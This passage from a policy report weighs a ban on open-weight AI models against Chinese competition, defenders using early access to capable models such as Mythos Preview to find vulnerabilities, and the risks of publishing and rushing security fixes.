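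The strongest practical objection to a ban is that the best open-weight models come from China. An American ban would stop Amazon from publishing Ergo's successor but leave Moonshot and Z.ai free to publish theirs. American researchers and small businesses would then depend more on foreign models, and criminals would lose little. Ansari also cites Gomes's argument that limits on open-weight models only displace risk unless governments control the hardware too. A ban would make more sense under an agreement that included China, and only for abilities serious enough that both governments wanted to keep them from criminals.

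### Repairing defences during the delay

Defenders can use the months between the arrival of a closed model and its open-weight equivalent to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners. Fasano and colleagues report that those partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similarly capable models became public. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after the announcement.

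The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes this as an admission that governments can no longer keep the ability to carry out such attacks from criminals. If so, giving defenders early access to a model is more useful than trying to keep it secret forever. A government could fund that access for hospitals, utilities and the volunteers who maintain widely used software.

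Developers still have to fix a flaw after it is found, and publishing the fix can help an attacker. The Firefox experiment exploited the time between Mozilla publishing a fix and users receiving it. Software makers could shorten that time by publishing security fixes only when the update is ready, and by installing urgent updates automatically. Open-source projects would have to be less open, because their volunteers normally discuss changes in public.

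Rushed updates are also risky. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Makers can reduce this risk by sending an update to a small group first, but that gives attackers more time to study the published fix before most users receive it.

Small organisations are the hardest to help. A gym is unlikely to employ anyone who could test its booking system, and no programme for critical software would give it priority. Starting with its supplier would work better, because a company that makes booking software for many gyms can add the missing ownership check for all of them in one update.
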